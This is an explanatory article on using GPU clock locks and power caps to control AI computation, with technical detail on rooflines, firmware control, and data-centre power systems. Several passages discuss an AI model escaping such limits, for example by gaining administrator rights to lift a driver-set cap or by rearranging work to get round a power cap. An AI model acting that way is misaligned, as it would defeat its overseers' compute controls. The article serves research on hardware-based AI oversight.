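# GPU throttling and power capping as a way to control what AI chips compute

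## What sets the speed of an AI chip

GPU throttling means deliberately running all or part of a graphics processing unit (GPU) more slowly than it could run. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they now also do much of the computation for training and running AI models because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once. An operator can slow a GPU while it is running. A *power cap* sets a limit in watts, and the chip lowers its clock (the signal that paces its circuits) only when it would otherwise exceed that limit. A *clock lock* fixes the clock frequency, or sets a maximum for it, regardless of how much power the chip draws. Other limits act on a single part of the chip, such as its arithmetic units, caches or links to other chips.

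Data centre operators slow chips to save electricity and protect the hardware. Manufacturers slow them to sell several products from one design or to meet an export rule. Since 2024, researchers have also proposed slowing chips to limit AI workloads that may be dangerous. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows down only on a trigger, which might come from a trusted authority. A slowed model either takes much longer to do the same work, which gives people time to investigate, or has to be replaced by a weaker model that needs less hardware.

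Whether a limit is good depends on its purpose. An operator who wants to save energy looks for a setting that cuts power without slowing the work, but that setting is useless to someone trying to restrain the work. They need *selectivity*, which means the limit should slow the targeted workload much more than other work on the same chip. The risk of evasion also depends on the purpose. An operator has little reason to cheat on a power cap it chose itself, but a buyer under an export rule may well have a reason, and Ma, Forzani and colleagues plan for an AI model that itself tries to escape the limit.

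Some limits are set at the factory. The full design behind NVIDIA's H100 chip has 144 processor cores, but NVIDIA (2022) lists products with 132 or 114 of them, and with 50 MB of one cache memory instead of the full 60 MB. US export rules also apply at this stage, because they cap the performance of chips that companies may sell to certain countries. Other limits can change while the chip is running. For example, NVIDIA lists the maximum power of its H200 chip as 700 W and marks the figure as configurable. A factory limit slows every workload for the life of the chip, while a runtime limit leaves the chip at full speed until somebody has a reason to slow it. However, a runtime limit needs a *limiter*, a circuit or a routine in the chip's low-level software (its *firmware*), which an attacker can attack.

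### One multiplication, from memory to the next chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, form large matrices, and running the model means multiplying intermediate results by them. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which share the Hopper design, the weights sit in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor die. The H200 has 141 GB of HBM, which transfers 4.8 terabytes per second to and from the processor.

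NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that to multiply two large matrices on a GPU, software first divides the result into tiles, typically of 256 by 128 entries. Each tile goes to one of the chip's *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), which are identical processor cores. The fastest H100 has 132 of them. To compute its tile, an SM multiplies a band of rows from the first matrix by a band of columns from the second, working along both bands piece by piece.

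Each piece comes from HBM through the *L2 cache*, the 50 MB memory on the die that all SMs share. SMs working on neighbouring tiles need the same rows or columns, so the first request fetches the data from HBM and later requests can find it in the cache. A copy engine then moves the piece into the SM's own *shared memory*, which NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* puts at 228 KB per SM. On Hopper chips, other SMs in the same group can also read and write this memory. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM* describes the last step, in which the data moves from shared memory into registers, tiny stores next to the arithmetic units. There the SM's four *tensor cores*, which only multiply small matrices and add up the products, turn the numbers into a running total. When the SM reaches the end of its rows and columns, it writes the finished tile back to memory.

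Many models are too large for one chip, so software splits their matrices among several. Suppose two chips each hold half of both matrices. Each chip multiplies its own halves and gets a full-sized table of partial sums. The chips then exchange these tables over the *interconnect*, the links between chips, and add them. NVIDIA's interconnect, NVLink, provides 900 GB a second to each H200, less than a fifth of the chip's HBM bandwidth.

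Every stage on this path has its own top speed. Slowing a stage with spare capacity does not reduce the overall speed until that stage becomes the bottleneck.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Engineers estimate the bottleneck from one ratio. The *arithmetic intensity* of a piece of work is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Dividing the operations by the chip's peak arithmetic rate gives the time the arithmetic takes, and dividing the bytes by the memory bandwidth gives the time the transfers take. A GPU can fetch the next piece while it multiplies the current one, so the whole job takes about as long as the longer of the two. It follows that

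speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

This is the *roofline model*. Plotted against intensity, speed climbs in a straight slope and then runs flat, like the edge of a roof.

The H200 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion, which applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros; Lenovo Press lists both rates.) Its memory can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the chip's balance point is about 206 operations per byte. Arithmetic speed limits workloads that do more operations per byte than this, and memory bandwidth limits those that do fewer.

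To see what a lower clock does, one needs to know where the 989 trillion comes from. Peak arithmetic speed is the number of operations an SM completes per clock tick, times the number of SMs, times the clock frequency. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* works this out for the older A100, whose 108 SMs at 1.41 GHz reach 312 trillion operations a second. The roofline calculation therefore assumes that arithmetic speed is proportional to the clock. It also assumes that memory keeps its pace, which is how a clock lock on the H200 behaves: according to Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, the lock slows the SMs and leaves HBM at its rated speed. Halving the clock then has these effects:

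| Operations per byte | Speed at full clock (trillion operations a second) | Speed at half clock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 494.5 | half as fast |
| 124 | 595 | 494.5 | 17% slower |
| 8 | 38.4 | 38.4 | none |

Halving the clock also halves the balance point, to 103, so the work in the middle row goes from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic speed. At 8 operations per byte, the clock would have to fall to about a twenty-sixth of its full speed before the model showed any slowdown.

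For two-byte numbers, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix has an intensity of MNK / (MK + NK + MN) operations per byte. When all three dimensions are 8,192, the intensity is 2,730. Reducing one side of the result to 128 lowers it to 124. When one matrix is a single column, the intensity is below 1, because the chip uses each weight it fetches only once.

The model is a first approximation. Fetching and multiplying never overlap perfectly, but even with no overlap, halving the clock would make the 1,000-operation work take 1.83 times as long instead of twice as long, and the 8-operation work only 4% longer, so the clock would still affect the first far more than the second. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the speed that H100s usually achieve at 80 to 85% of the advertised peak. A similar shortfall on the H200 would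 lower its balance point to roughly 165 to 175. Jobs too small to occupy all the SMs run slowly whatever their intensity.

The model is least reliable at the factor of twenty-six. When Ma, Afzal and colleagues ran small language models on an H200, some of the models had already slowed down at a fifth of the full clock speed. In their set-up, the GPU sat idle between pieces of work, and slower arithmetic first filled that idle time and then made the job take longer.

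The multiplication reaches 2,730 operations per byte only if each number crosses from HBM once. A 256-by-128 tile on its own performs only about 85 operations for each byte its SM requests. If the L2 cache did not let SMs reuse each other's data, even this multiplication would fall below the balance point. A limit on that cache can therefore slow work that otherwise has plenty of memory bandwidth.

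The balance point has been rising. NVIDIA's V100, two generations before Hopper, balanced at 139 operations per byte. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening. If it does, a given cut in the clock will slow fewer kinds of work on each new generation.

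### Prefill, decode and training

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It answers a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it reads the whole prompt at once. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The system stores intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache*, which grows with the answer, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step.

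For the multiplications that involve weights, arithmetic intensity is roughly equal to the number of tokens the chip processes together. A prompt of a few hundred tokens is already past the H200's balance point. Decode for a single user processes one token per step, at about one operation per byte. (Ma, Afzal and colleagues measured about 8, since the hardware pads a single column out to a block eight wide and counts the padding as work.)

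Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, illustrates the difference. Its weights take up 26 GB, and How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts its KV cache for 8,192 tokens at 6.7 GB. At the H200's peak rates, processing a prompt of that length takes about 0.2 seconds of arithmetic, compared with 5 milliseconds to fetch the weights. Generating each token of the answer then requires reading the weights and the cache again, 32.7 GB in all. That takes 6.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds. Halving the clock therefore doubles the user's wait for the first word but doesn't slow the words after it.

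Serving many users together narrows the gap, because each pass over the weights then produces a token for every user. About 206 simultaneous requests would bring the weight-reading part of decode up to the H200's balance point. But each request needs its own KV cache, and 206 caches of 6.7 GB would fill nearly ten H200s. Newer models have smaller caches, so larger batches fit. Even then, *attention*, the step that reads the caches, stays at around one operation per byte in ordinary designs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that memory bandwidth limits attention at any batch size.

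The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that very short and very long prompts make prefill more memory-bound, while large batches make decode more compute-bound. Model design also matters. Ma and Patterson write that diffusion models, which generate all tokens together and then refine them, increase only the demand for arithmetic.

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that they spend almost all their time in decode, where memory bandwidth and capacity set the speed. Lowering the chip's clock therefore affects this reasoning less than other work, which makes the trend toward such models a problem for anyone hoping to restrain a model this way. Ma and Patterson note that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so whoever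 sets a clock limit may be able to treat the two phases separately.

Like prefill, training is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, because the chip processes a very large batch of text and uses each weight many times per fetch from memory. Training also takes more arithmetic than prefill, which runs only the forward pass. In each layer of a simplified model, the forward pass takes two large matrix multiplications, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes four.

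In training, chips must also exchange data with each other at every step. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their *gradients*, the proposed adjustments to the weights, so that all copies stay identical. The volume of gradients depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the size of a chip's share, so a chip with too small a share finishes its arithmetic before the exchange is complete and has to wait. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* shows that avoiding this wait requires more tokens per chip than the chip's arithmetic rate divided by its link bandwidth. For Google's TPU v5p, an AI chip that is not a GPU, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip over one set of links and 850 over all three. At 850 tokens per chip, training Llama 3 70B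 with 16 million tokens per step could use about 18,800 chips before the links slowed it down.

By the same condition, links ten times slower would raise the threshold tenfold. A lower clock reduces the threshold, because slower arithmetic leaves more time for the exchange. A clock limit and a link limit on the same training run therefore partly cancel out.

### Power

Each time a wire inside the chip switches on, the power supply has to charge it. The power that goes into this switching, the *dynamic* power, is

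dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Activity is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, capacitance is the charge the circuits store per volt, and frequency is the clock rate. The chip also draws power that does not depend on the SM clock, including power lost to current leaking through idle transistors and power used by the HBM.

Halving the clock speed alone halves the dynamic power. But a job limited by arithmetic speed then takes twice as long, so it uses the same dynamic energy, and the chip draws its remaining power for twice as long. Lowering the voltage as well reduces the dynamic energy, because dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and a slower clock gives them the time they need. Engineers call adjusting both together *dynamic voltage and frequency scaling*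 (DVFS).

Suppose a hypothetical chip draws 700 W, of which 500 W is dynamic power. At half the clock speed and the same voltage, it draws 450 W, but a job limited by arithmetic uses 29% more energy than at full speed because it takes twice as long. If the voltage also falls to 80% of its original level, the chip draws 360 W and the job uses only 3% more energy than at full speed. A job limited by memory takes no longer at the lower clock speed, so its energy use falls in proportion to the power.

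The fixed part of a chip's power draw can be large. Ma, Afzal and colleagues found that cutting the H200's clock to a fifth during decode reduced power only by a factor of about 1.5. In most of their decode runs, the H200 drew less than half of its rated 700 W because its tensor cores were mostly idle, so a power cap above what it drew had no effect.

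## How clock and power limits are set and enforced

An operator sets a clock lock or a power cap with a single command on the server that holds the GPU. For NVIDIA chips, the usual command-line tool is nvidia-smi. It passes the request to the *driver*, the software through which the server's operating system controls the GPU. The driver runs on the server's main processor (CPU) and sends the request over a bus to the GPU, where the power-management firmware works out a clock frequency and a matching voltage. The firmware then adjusts the clock generator and the voltage regulator that supplies the processor die. It raises the voltage before the clock to speed the chip up, and lowers the clock before the voltage to slow it down.

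Each GPU model accepts a fixed range of clock and power settings. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, gives the A100's range as 100 to 400 W for power caps and 0.2 to 1.4 GHz for the SM clock. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (Velička, Vysocky and Riha, 2025) counts 81 clock settings on the same chip, which puts them 15 MHz apart. It also notes that most accelerators run all their cores at one frequency, so a clock lock on them applies to every program sharing the chip.

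NVIDIA now also offers ready-made profiles. Its "Max-Q" profile for AI inference sets a power limit, a maximum clock, a voltage curve and a memory clock together (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*). AMD has its own management tools, but its chips work in much the same way. On the MI300X, however, the firmware also changes the speed of the on-chip network to stay within the power limit.

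### The control loop

Once a limit is set, the firmware enforces it in a loop. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop on the MI300X, which adjusts the chip every one to a few milliseconds. Sensors measure the board's power draw and the chip's temperature, and the firmware compares the readings with the limits. It lowers the clock and voltage if a reading is over its limit, and otherwise raises them until the board reaches its power limit or the clock reaches its maximum. Each adjustment relies on recent readings, so the loop works well as long as the next few milliseconds of work resemble the last few.

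The operator can also find out why a chip is running slowly. A 2022 printout in SeiMaxim's *nvidia smi cheat sheet* has separate entries for an idle chip, a clock setting, a software power cap, overheating and an emergency power brake. Velička and colleagues checked these entries during their tests and discarded measurements taken while the chip was too hot.

Firmware is too slow to deal with the sharpest power spikes, so circuits have to handle those. Jain and colleagues cite an industry specification from the Open Compute Project, which sets how far above its rated power a board may go and for how long. For a chip rated at 700 W, it works out as follows:

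| Power draw | Longest time allowed | What has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 W | 20 microseconds | circuits |
| 1,190 W | 2 milliseconds | circuits or firmware |
| 1,050 W | 5 milliseconds | firmware |
| 875 W | 10 milliseconds | firmware |
| 770 W | 20 milliseconds | firmware |
| 700 W | no limit | firmware |

This protection must not fail, because an uncontrolled spike can destroy the voltage regulator or start a fire. The circuits can respond by briefly shutting down parts of the chip or by cutting the clock.

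### Reacting to power or fixing the clock

A power cap lowers the threshold that the firmware's control loop compares with its power readings, so the firmware throttles the chip only after power draw has exceeded the cap. A clock lock doesn't depend on these readings, because it limits the frequencies that the firmware can choose.

Patel, Choukse and colleagues compared a power cap with a clock lock in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), the published version of the Microsoft study. They ran BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on eight A100s. Each request drew a short burst of high power during prefill, then lower, steadier power for much longer during decode. With a cap of 325 W per GPU, some of the bursts still exceeded the cap before the clock came down. Locking the clock at 1.1 GHz limited the bursts from the start, but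 it also slowed the chip when power was already low. They concluded that a lock was the more reliable way to reduce power on demand.

Kim and colleagues disagree about GPUs that only decode. Such a GPU draws steady power, so a cap slightly below its usual draw is always active. On NVIDIA's B200, a cap like this saved more energy than either of the fixed clocks they compared it with. However, to find the right cap, they had to run the actual model on its serving software for about an hour, and they repeat this calibration whenever the software changes. Someone who does not know what a chip is running cannot do this. A cap chosen without calibration may have no effect, as happened in most of the decode runs that Ma, Afzal and colleagues measured on the H200. A clock lock is therefore more predictable than a power cap for an outside authority.

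A chip can run below its locked clock speed because the firmware still lowers the clock if the chip gets too hot or draws too much power. Velička and colleagues had to skip some frequencies because the chip could not sustain them. This is inconvenient for energy research, but it does not weaken a lock used as a restraint, which only needs to set a maximum speed.

### How long a change takes

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a command sent through the driver usually takes effect within a few milliseconds. Later measurements found longer and less regular delays. Velička and colleagues ran a short arithmetic loop on every SM, sent a command to change the clock, and measured the time until the slowest SM was running the loop at its new speed. They repeated this hundreds of times for each pair of frequencies and removed outliers. On an A100, the longest delay for any pair was 23 milliseconds.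 On a GH200, which has a Hopper GPU, each pair's longest delay averaged 23 milliseconds, but the change from 1,095 to 1,260 MHz once took 477 milliseconds. The target frequency affected the delay more than the starting frequency did. Delays also differed among four A100s in the same server, though none was consistently slower than the others.

Newer chips can take longer to change clock speed. In *AdaptShift*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed 2,000 reductions in clock speed on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. The median delay was 9.5 milliseconds on the H20, 10.6 on the A40 and 22.9 on the GB200, the newest of the three. On the H20, about one reduction in twenty took more than 100 milliseconds.

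These delays are about as long as the work itself. On the H20, a 14-billion-parameter model serving eight requests at once took 14 milliseconds for one decode step. If a controller adjusts the clock step by step to save energy, the work may therefore change before the new clock speed takes effect. The delay hardly matters for stopping a dangerous workload, because even if a change took 477 milliseconds, a model running at that pace would produce only about 34 more tokens per request.

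A command can also bypass the driver and reach the GPU through the server's *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer with its own connection to the data centre. Engineers call this route *out-of-band* and the route through the driver *in-band*. Patel and colleagues found that out-of-band commands took up to 40 seconds to change a clock or power limit on an A100 server, which is thousands of times longer than a typical in-band change takes. Some out-of-band commands also failed without an error message.

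Cloud companies use the slow out-of-band route because they often have no other. When a customer rents a virtual machine with a GPU, the provider usually assigns the whole GPU to that machine. The customer's copy of the driver then controls the GPU, so the provider can reach it only out-of-band.

### Limits across a whole data centre

Data centres already use these controls on thousands of GPUs at once, mainly to avoid overloading their power supply. Patel and colleagues found that the GPU servers running inference at a large cloud provider never drew more than 79% of the power set aside for them, because requests arrive at different times and so their power peaks rarely coincide. Training servers reached 97%, since all the chips in a training job work in step. The provider could use the spare 21% to power more inference servers, as long as it slows the GPUs when too many are busy at once.

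In POLCA, the system that Patel and colleagues designed for this, a power manager monitors the power of a whole row of racks and sends limits to each server's management controller, which passes them to the GPUs. When the row reaches 80% of its power budget, POLCA lowers the clocks of low-priority work from a maximum of 1,410 MHz to 1,275 MHz. At 89%, it lowers them to 1,110 MHz and, if that is not enough, also limits high-priority work to 1,305 MHz. The designers chose 89% because of the 40-second delay. In the provider's records, power never rose by more than 11.8% in 40 seconds, so the slower clocks would nearly always take effect in time. POLCA lifts each limit only after power has fallen five percentage points below the level that triggered it, to avoid repeatedly switching the limit on and off.

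If power still reaches the maximum, POLCA uses the *power brake*, an emergency signal that forces every GPU down to 288 MHz. The brake takes about 5 seconds, while the backup power supplies allow 10 seconds to bring an overload under control. In a simulation that Patel and colleagues based on six weeks of real power records, POLCA never needed the brake with 30% more servers in the row.

The power brake is the closest thing in ordinary use to an emergency stop for AI chips. It leaves an A100 with about a fifth of its full clock speed, which should cut prefill and training speed by around 80%. Patel and colleagues describe the brake as bringing chips almost to a standstill, but decode may slow much less. At a similar fraction of the H200's clock, three of the five small models that Ma, Afzal and colleagues tested still generated short answers for a single user at full speed. If the brake lowers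 only the SM clock, a small model might run almost normally with it on.

Meta uses a newer system called Dimmer. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of work on a data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Dimmer records the load on each switchboard and power panel every second and averages it over seven seconds. When the average approaches 97% of the equipment's capacity, Dimmer gradually lowers the power caps of the GPUs on all the racks that equipment supplies. It can wait seven seconds because circuit breakers do not trip at once, and a main switchboard tolerates a 20% overload for about 45 seconds.

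Dimmer spreads the reduction over many GPUs because the chips in a training job wait for the slowest one at each step, so a deep cut to one GPU would slow the entire job. Meta wants to avoid that, but the same effect would help an authority slow a training run by controlling only some of its chips. Dimmer also protects the largest training jobs and slows smaller ones first, which is the reverse of what such an authority would want.

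### Errors in the readings

The power readings in the loop are imperfect. According to Jain and colleagues, a sensor at the board's power supply is very accurate, but its readings lag. The chip can also estimate its power use from its own digital activity, which is faster but less exact. Designers allow for the delay and the inexactness by setting the protective threshold low, so a chip may slow down before it has to.

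People who monitor GPUs from outside the control loop get coarser readings. The H200's energy counter updates only about ten times a second. That is too slow to catch short events but good enough for long runs, and Ma, Afzal and colleagues found that the counter agreed within 2% with power samples taken every 50 milliseconds. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) sampled 756 GPUs once a second for a month and accepted that they would miss events shorter than a second. They could measure only whole devices, because NVIDIA offers no breakdown between arithmetic, memory and links that works across its chips. A high power reading also doesn't prove that a chip is working. One L40S, a server GPU, drew about 110 W while a program was loaded but idle, and 35 W after the program ended.

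At Meta, the power supplies in the racks consistently reported more power than the racks were using. Engineers discovered this by comparing the supplies' readings with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors further up the supply line. They now use the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum, which is close to the true value. Without this correction, Meta would have left part of its electricity unused.

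Short power spikes can trigger throttling. Jain and colleagues ran a language model on an MI300X, which has a power limit of 750 W. The chip's power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds, but readings taken every millisecond showed frequent peaks above the limit, especially during prefill. The firmware cut the clock after each peak. About 80% of the peaks in AI workloads were less than 20% over the limit, but a few reached 1.7 times the limit. The peaks occur because a model runs as a series of small programs, many of them shorter than a millisecond, and some do far more arithmetic per byte than others. The firmware picks a high clock during a light program, and the next, heavier program draws too much power at that clock.

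Jain and colleagues reduced the peaks by setting a maximum clock and fixing the memory clock. These settings, combined with changes to how the hardware responds, made the work 3 to 12% faster than under AMD's standard power management. A clock limit can therefore speed up a chip that would otherwise keep overshooting and slowing down.

Schultheis, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference*, found a similar effect on NVIDIA hardware. They trained a small language model on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. The model's final layer alternated between long stretches of heavy arithmetic, which made the chip throttle, and stretches of waiting for memory. Splitting this layer's work into smaller pieces made the two alternate more quickly and cut training time from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 16 minutes 30 seconds. Average power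 rose from 165 to 178 W, so the chip had previously been throttling even though its average power was below what it could sustain. On an L40S, which has better cooling and a less restrictive power limit, a test program built to reproduce the effect ran only 2.5% faster.

Power also depends on the numbers a chip multiplies. If every number is zero, hardly any wires switch, so the chip uses less dynamic power. Schultheis and colleagues ran the same test program on the L40S with ordinary numbers and then with only zeros. Each round took 796 milliseconds at 345 W with ordinary numbers and 631 milliseconds at 267 W with zeros, although the number of operations was the same.

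The amount of arithmetic a chip can do under a power cap therefore varies with the data and with how programmers arrange the job, and someone could try to exploit this to get around the cap. The L40S result shows how much the data can matter, but it doesn't show what an evader would gain, because computing on matrices full of zeros does no useful work. Rearranging the work does help, but only by a few percent on the L40S. A clock lock leaves less to exploit, because the peak number of operations per second depends on the clock and not on the data.

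### Who can set and lift a limit

On a server, normally only the administrator can change a limit. NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, a reference for programmers, lists a "no permission" error for users who try to set the GPU's clocks without the necessary rights. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, clock and power settings return to their defaults between program runs unless someone turns on *persistence mode*, which keeps the driver loaded. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi states that only *root*, the account with full control of the operating system, can turn on this mode.

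These rules work well when the administrator wants to restrain ordinary users. For example, the computing centre where Ma, Afzal and colleagues work limits its H200s to 600 W instead of the default 700 W. A user without administrator rights has to work within that limit.

Cloud customers often have administrator rights. Patel and colleagues set their power caps and clock locks from inside virtual machines, with the same access as any other customer. A customer with this access can also remove a limit that was set through the driver. The provider can still impose a limit through the out-of-band route, which doesn't depend on the customer's driver, though it may have to wait 40 seconds.

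Neither route restrains a company that owns its servers and runs its own data centre, because its administrators control both the driver and the management controllers and can lift a limit with the same tools they used to set it. An AI system that gained administrator rights on a server could also lift the limit through the driver. An inspector who checked the limit with nvidia-smi would be relying on software that the administrators control.

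Administrators cannot change some limits with the standard management tools. For example, they cannot raise an A100's power cap above 400 W, because the chip does not accept a higher setting. A limit meant to bind administrators would also have to be in the firmware or circuits, below the driver. Only someone other than the administrator should be able to change it, and the chip would have to reject firmware that the manufacturer had not signed. Today's GPUs already have the sensors, firmware and clock controls to slow themselves within a fraction of a second, but their standard management tools leave that decision to the administrator.

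## What clock and power limits do to speed and energy use

A watt is one joule per second, so the energy a chip uses for each token is

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second.

A lower limit saves energy only if it cuts power by a larger fraction than it cuts speed. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany, reports a test in which lowering the power cap on the same chip sometimes saved energy and sometimes did not. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on a server with four H200s, using the largest batches that ran stably, and changed the cap in steps of 100 W. The last column below divides each cap by the measured speed, assuming the chip draws all the power the cap allows.

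| Power cap | Tokens per second per chip | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 2,418 | 0.29 |
| 600 W | 2,290 | 0.26 |
| 500 W | 2,064 | 0.24 |
| 400 W | 1,804 | 0.22 |
| 300 W | 1,255 | 0.24 |
| 200 W | 572 | 0.35 |

As power drops from 700 to 400 W, speed falls by a smaller percentage, so each token takes 23% less energy. From 400 to 200 W, power halves but speed falls by 68%, so each token takes 58% more energy. At 200 W, the chip is slower and less efficient than at 700 W.

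Efficiency peaks in the middle of the range because higher voltage wastes energy at the top and the chip's fixed power draw wastes it at the bottom. The location of the peak also depends on the chip and the workload. The H100 was most efficient at 300 W when running Llama and at 400 W when training it. The H200 was most efficient at 400 W for most workloads, but at 500 W for Llama training.

Early tests on older chips suggested that power caps could save energy with little loss of speed. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on the A100 and its predecessor, the V100, in which caps saved 22 to 32% of the energy for training image-recognition networks with only small slowdowns. For inference on the A100, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports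 that lowering the cap from 250 to 175 W saved 23% of the energy. A 150 W cap saved 33 to 35% but made the runs longer. The paper also reports savings of 22 to 24% for LLaMA-65B, an older and larger Meta model, with a 5 to 8% loss of speed. In tests on newer chips, some caps had no effect and others reduced speed far more.

### Decode on an H200

The decode runs in which Ma, Afzal and colleagues found that caps had no effect were part of a larger test at the Erlangen centre. They tested five language models of about four billion parameters on a single H200, using five power caps from 280 to 700 W and five clock settings from 390 to 1,980 MHz. Batches ranged from 1 to 32 requests, and answers from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

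The caps changed decode throughput by less than 3% for single requests with answers of up to 32,000 tokens and for batches with answers of about 1,000 tokens. The chip drew only 147 to 292 W in these runs. For example, when running a model with a common form of attention, it drew 215 W under a 700 W cap and 211 W under a 280 W cap. An operator who saw the 211 W reading might wrongly conclude that the cap had kept the chip below 280 W.

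Locking the clock at 780 MHz, about 40% of the maximum, cut decode energy for 1,000-token answers by 21 to 32%. Throughput fell by about 1% or less in all but one case, where it fell by 4%. Even slower clocks could not save much more, because the chip still draws about two-thirds of its power at a fifth of the clock speed. Raising the clock setting from 1,590 to 1,980 MHz increased power by about 9% but barely increased throughput.

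In large batches with 16,000 or more output tokens per request, the models with ordinary attention drew far more power, in some cases close to 700 W, because the chip had to read many large KV caches at each step. A 280 W cap then cut their throughput by up to 44%. To stay within 5% of full speed, they needed a clock of 1,590 MHz, which saved less than 10% of the energy. On the same chip, a model of similar size kept its speed even under the 280 W cap. That model mostly uses Gated DeltaNet, a design that summarises earlier text in a store of fixed size.

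Some of the low power draw came from the software, because the researchers used a mode in which the server's CPU launches each small GPU program separately. For short answers, this left the GPU idle more than half the time. Faster software cuts this idle time, so the chip draws more power and may hit a cap sooner. The finding that a 280 W cap has almost no effect may therefore not hold for commercial services that keep their GPUs busier. The savings also cover only the GPU. If it used 57% of a server's energy, a 32% saving on the GPU would be an 18% saving for the server.

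*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 test on NVIDIA's Volta chips, the V100's generation, in which power caps saved energy more reliably than lower clocks. That test ran a scientific workflow, not a language model. Ma, Afzal and colleagues found that the best cap and the best clock lock used similar amounts of energy when the chip drew enough power for the cap to take effect.

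### The cliff on a Blackwell card

A cap that does take effect can cause a much larger loss than 44%. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two RTX PRO 6000 cards from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, each of which can draw up to 600 W. They split Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, across the cards and gave it mathematics problems one at a time.

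Each card drew about 420 W without a tight cap, so caps of 500 and 600 W had no effect. A 400 W cap reduced power slightly and left the speed at about 48 tokens a second. At 300 W, speed fell 3.1 times, to about 15 tokens a second, and the server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. The server's total power must therefore have fallen by only about a fifth. The CPUs, fans and other parts outside the GPUs used 41 to 45% of the server's power in the main tests, and they kept running while each token took three times as long.

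The Erlangen cap of 280 W was 40% of the H200's maximum, and the Blackwell cap of 300 W was 50% of that card's maximum. The Blackwell cap reduced performance far more, despite being the higher percentage, because it was 120 W below what the card was drawing. For short answers on the H200, the 280 W cap was above or only just below the chip's power draw. The Blackwell cards also had less idle time to absorb a slowdown. In a separate coding test on the same server, their utilisation was close to 100% while the model was generating text.

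The size of the drop probably depends on how a GPU divides its power between its memory and the rest of the chip. Ujeniya and colleagues tested H100s and H200s with power caps from 200 to 700 W, running each test program 50 times per cap on every GPU. The caps lowered the SM clock but never the memory clock. The H200's memory drew up to about 220 W, and the H100's up to about 120 W. If the H200's memory kept drawing 220 W, a 400 W cap would leave 180 W for the rest of the chip, including the processor cores, and a 300 W cap would leave 80 W. Lowering the cap by a quarter would therefore cut that remaining power by more than half.

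When the cores run slowly enough, they can't request data as fast as the memory can supply it. In a program that mostly streams data, the H200's memory bandwidth fell at caps of 300 W and below. At 200 W its SMs dropped to 345 MHz, their lowest speed, and the chip still drew about 250 W. The H100 kept its full bandwidth at 200 W because its memory needs less power. The same explanation is plausible for the Blackwell cards' sharp drop in performance, but it is unconfirmed because those cards use a different type of memory and Luo and colleagues did not measure its power separately.

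The same 300 W cap did little harm when the Blackwell server handled many users. With four new requests arriving each second, the server used 1,167 millijoules per token at 300 W and 1,215 at 400 W, which made 300 W the most efficient cap in the test. If the rest of the server drew the same power as before, throughput fell by only about a tenth. The 4% energy saving may not be real, though, because another run at the same request rate, with the cards drawing about 396 W each, used 1,147 millijoules per token, less than either capped run.

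The slowdown was smaller partly because the server had spare capacity. It produced 1,158 tokens a second at four requests per second, but could reach 1,494 when more requests came in. The cap must also have slowed this work less than it slowed a single request, because a threefold loss of capacity would have left the server with only about 480 tokens a second. Luo and colleagues do not report the clock speeds that might explain why.

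### Training under a power cap

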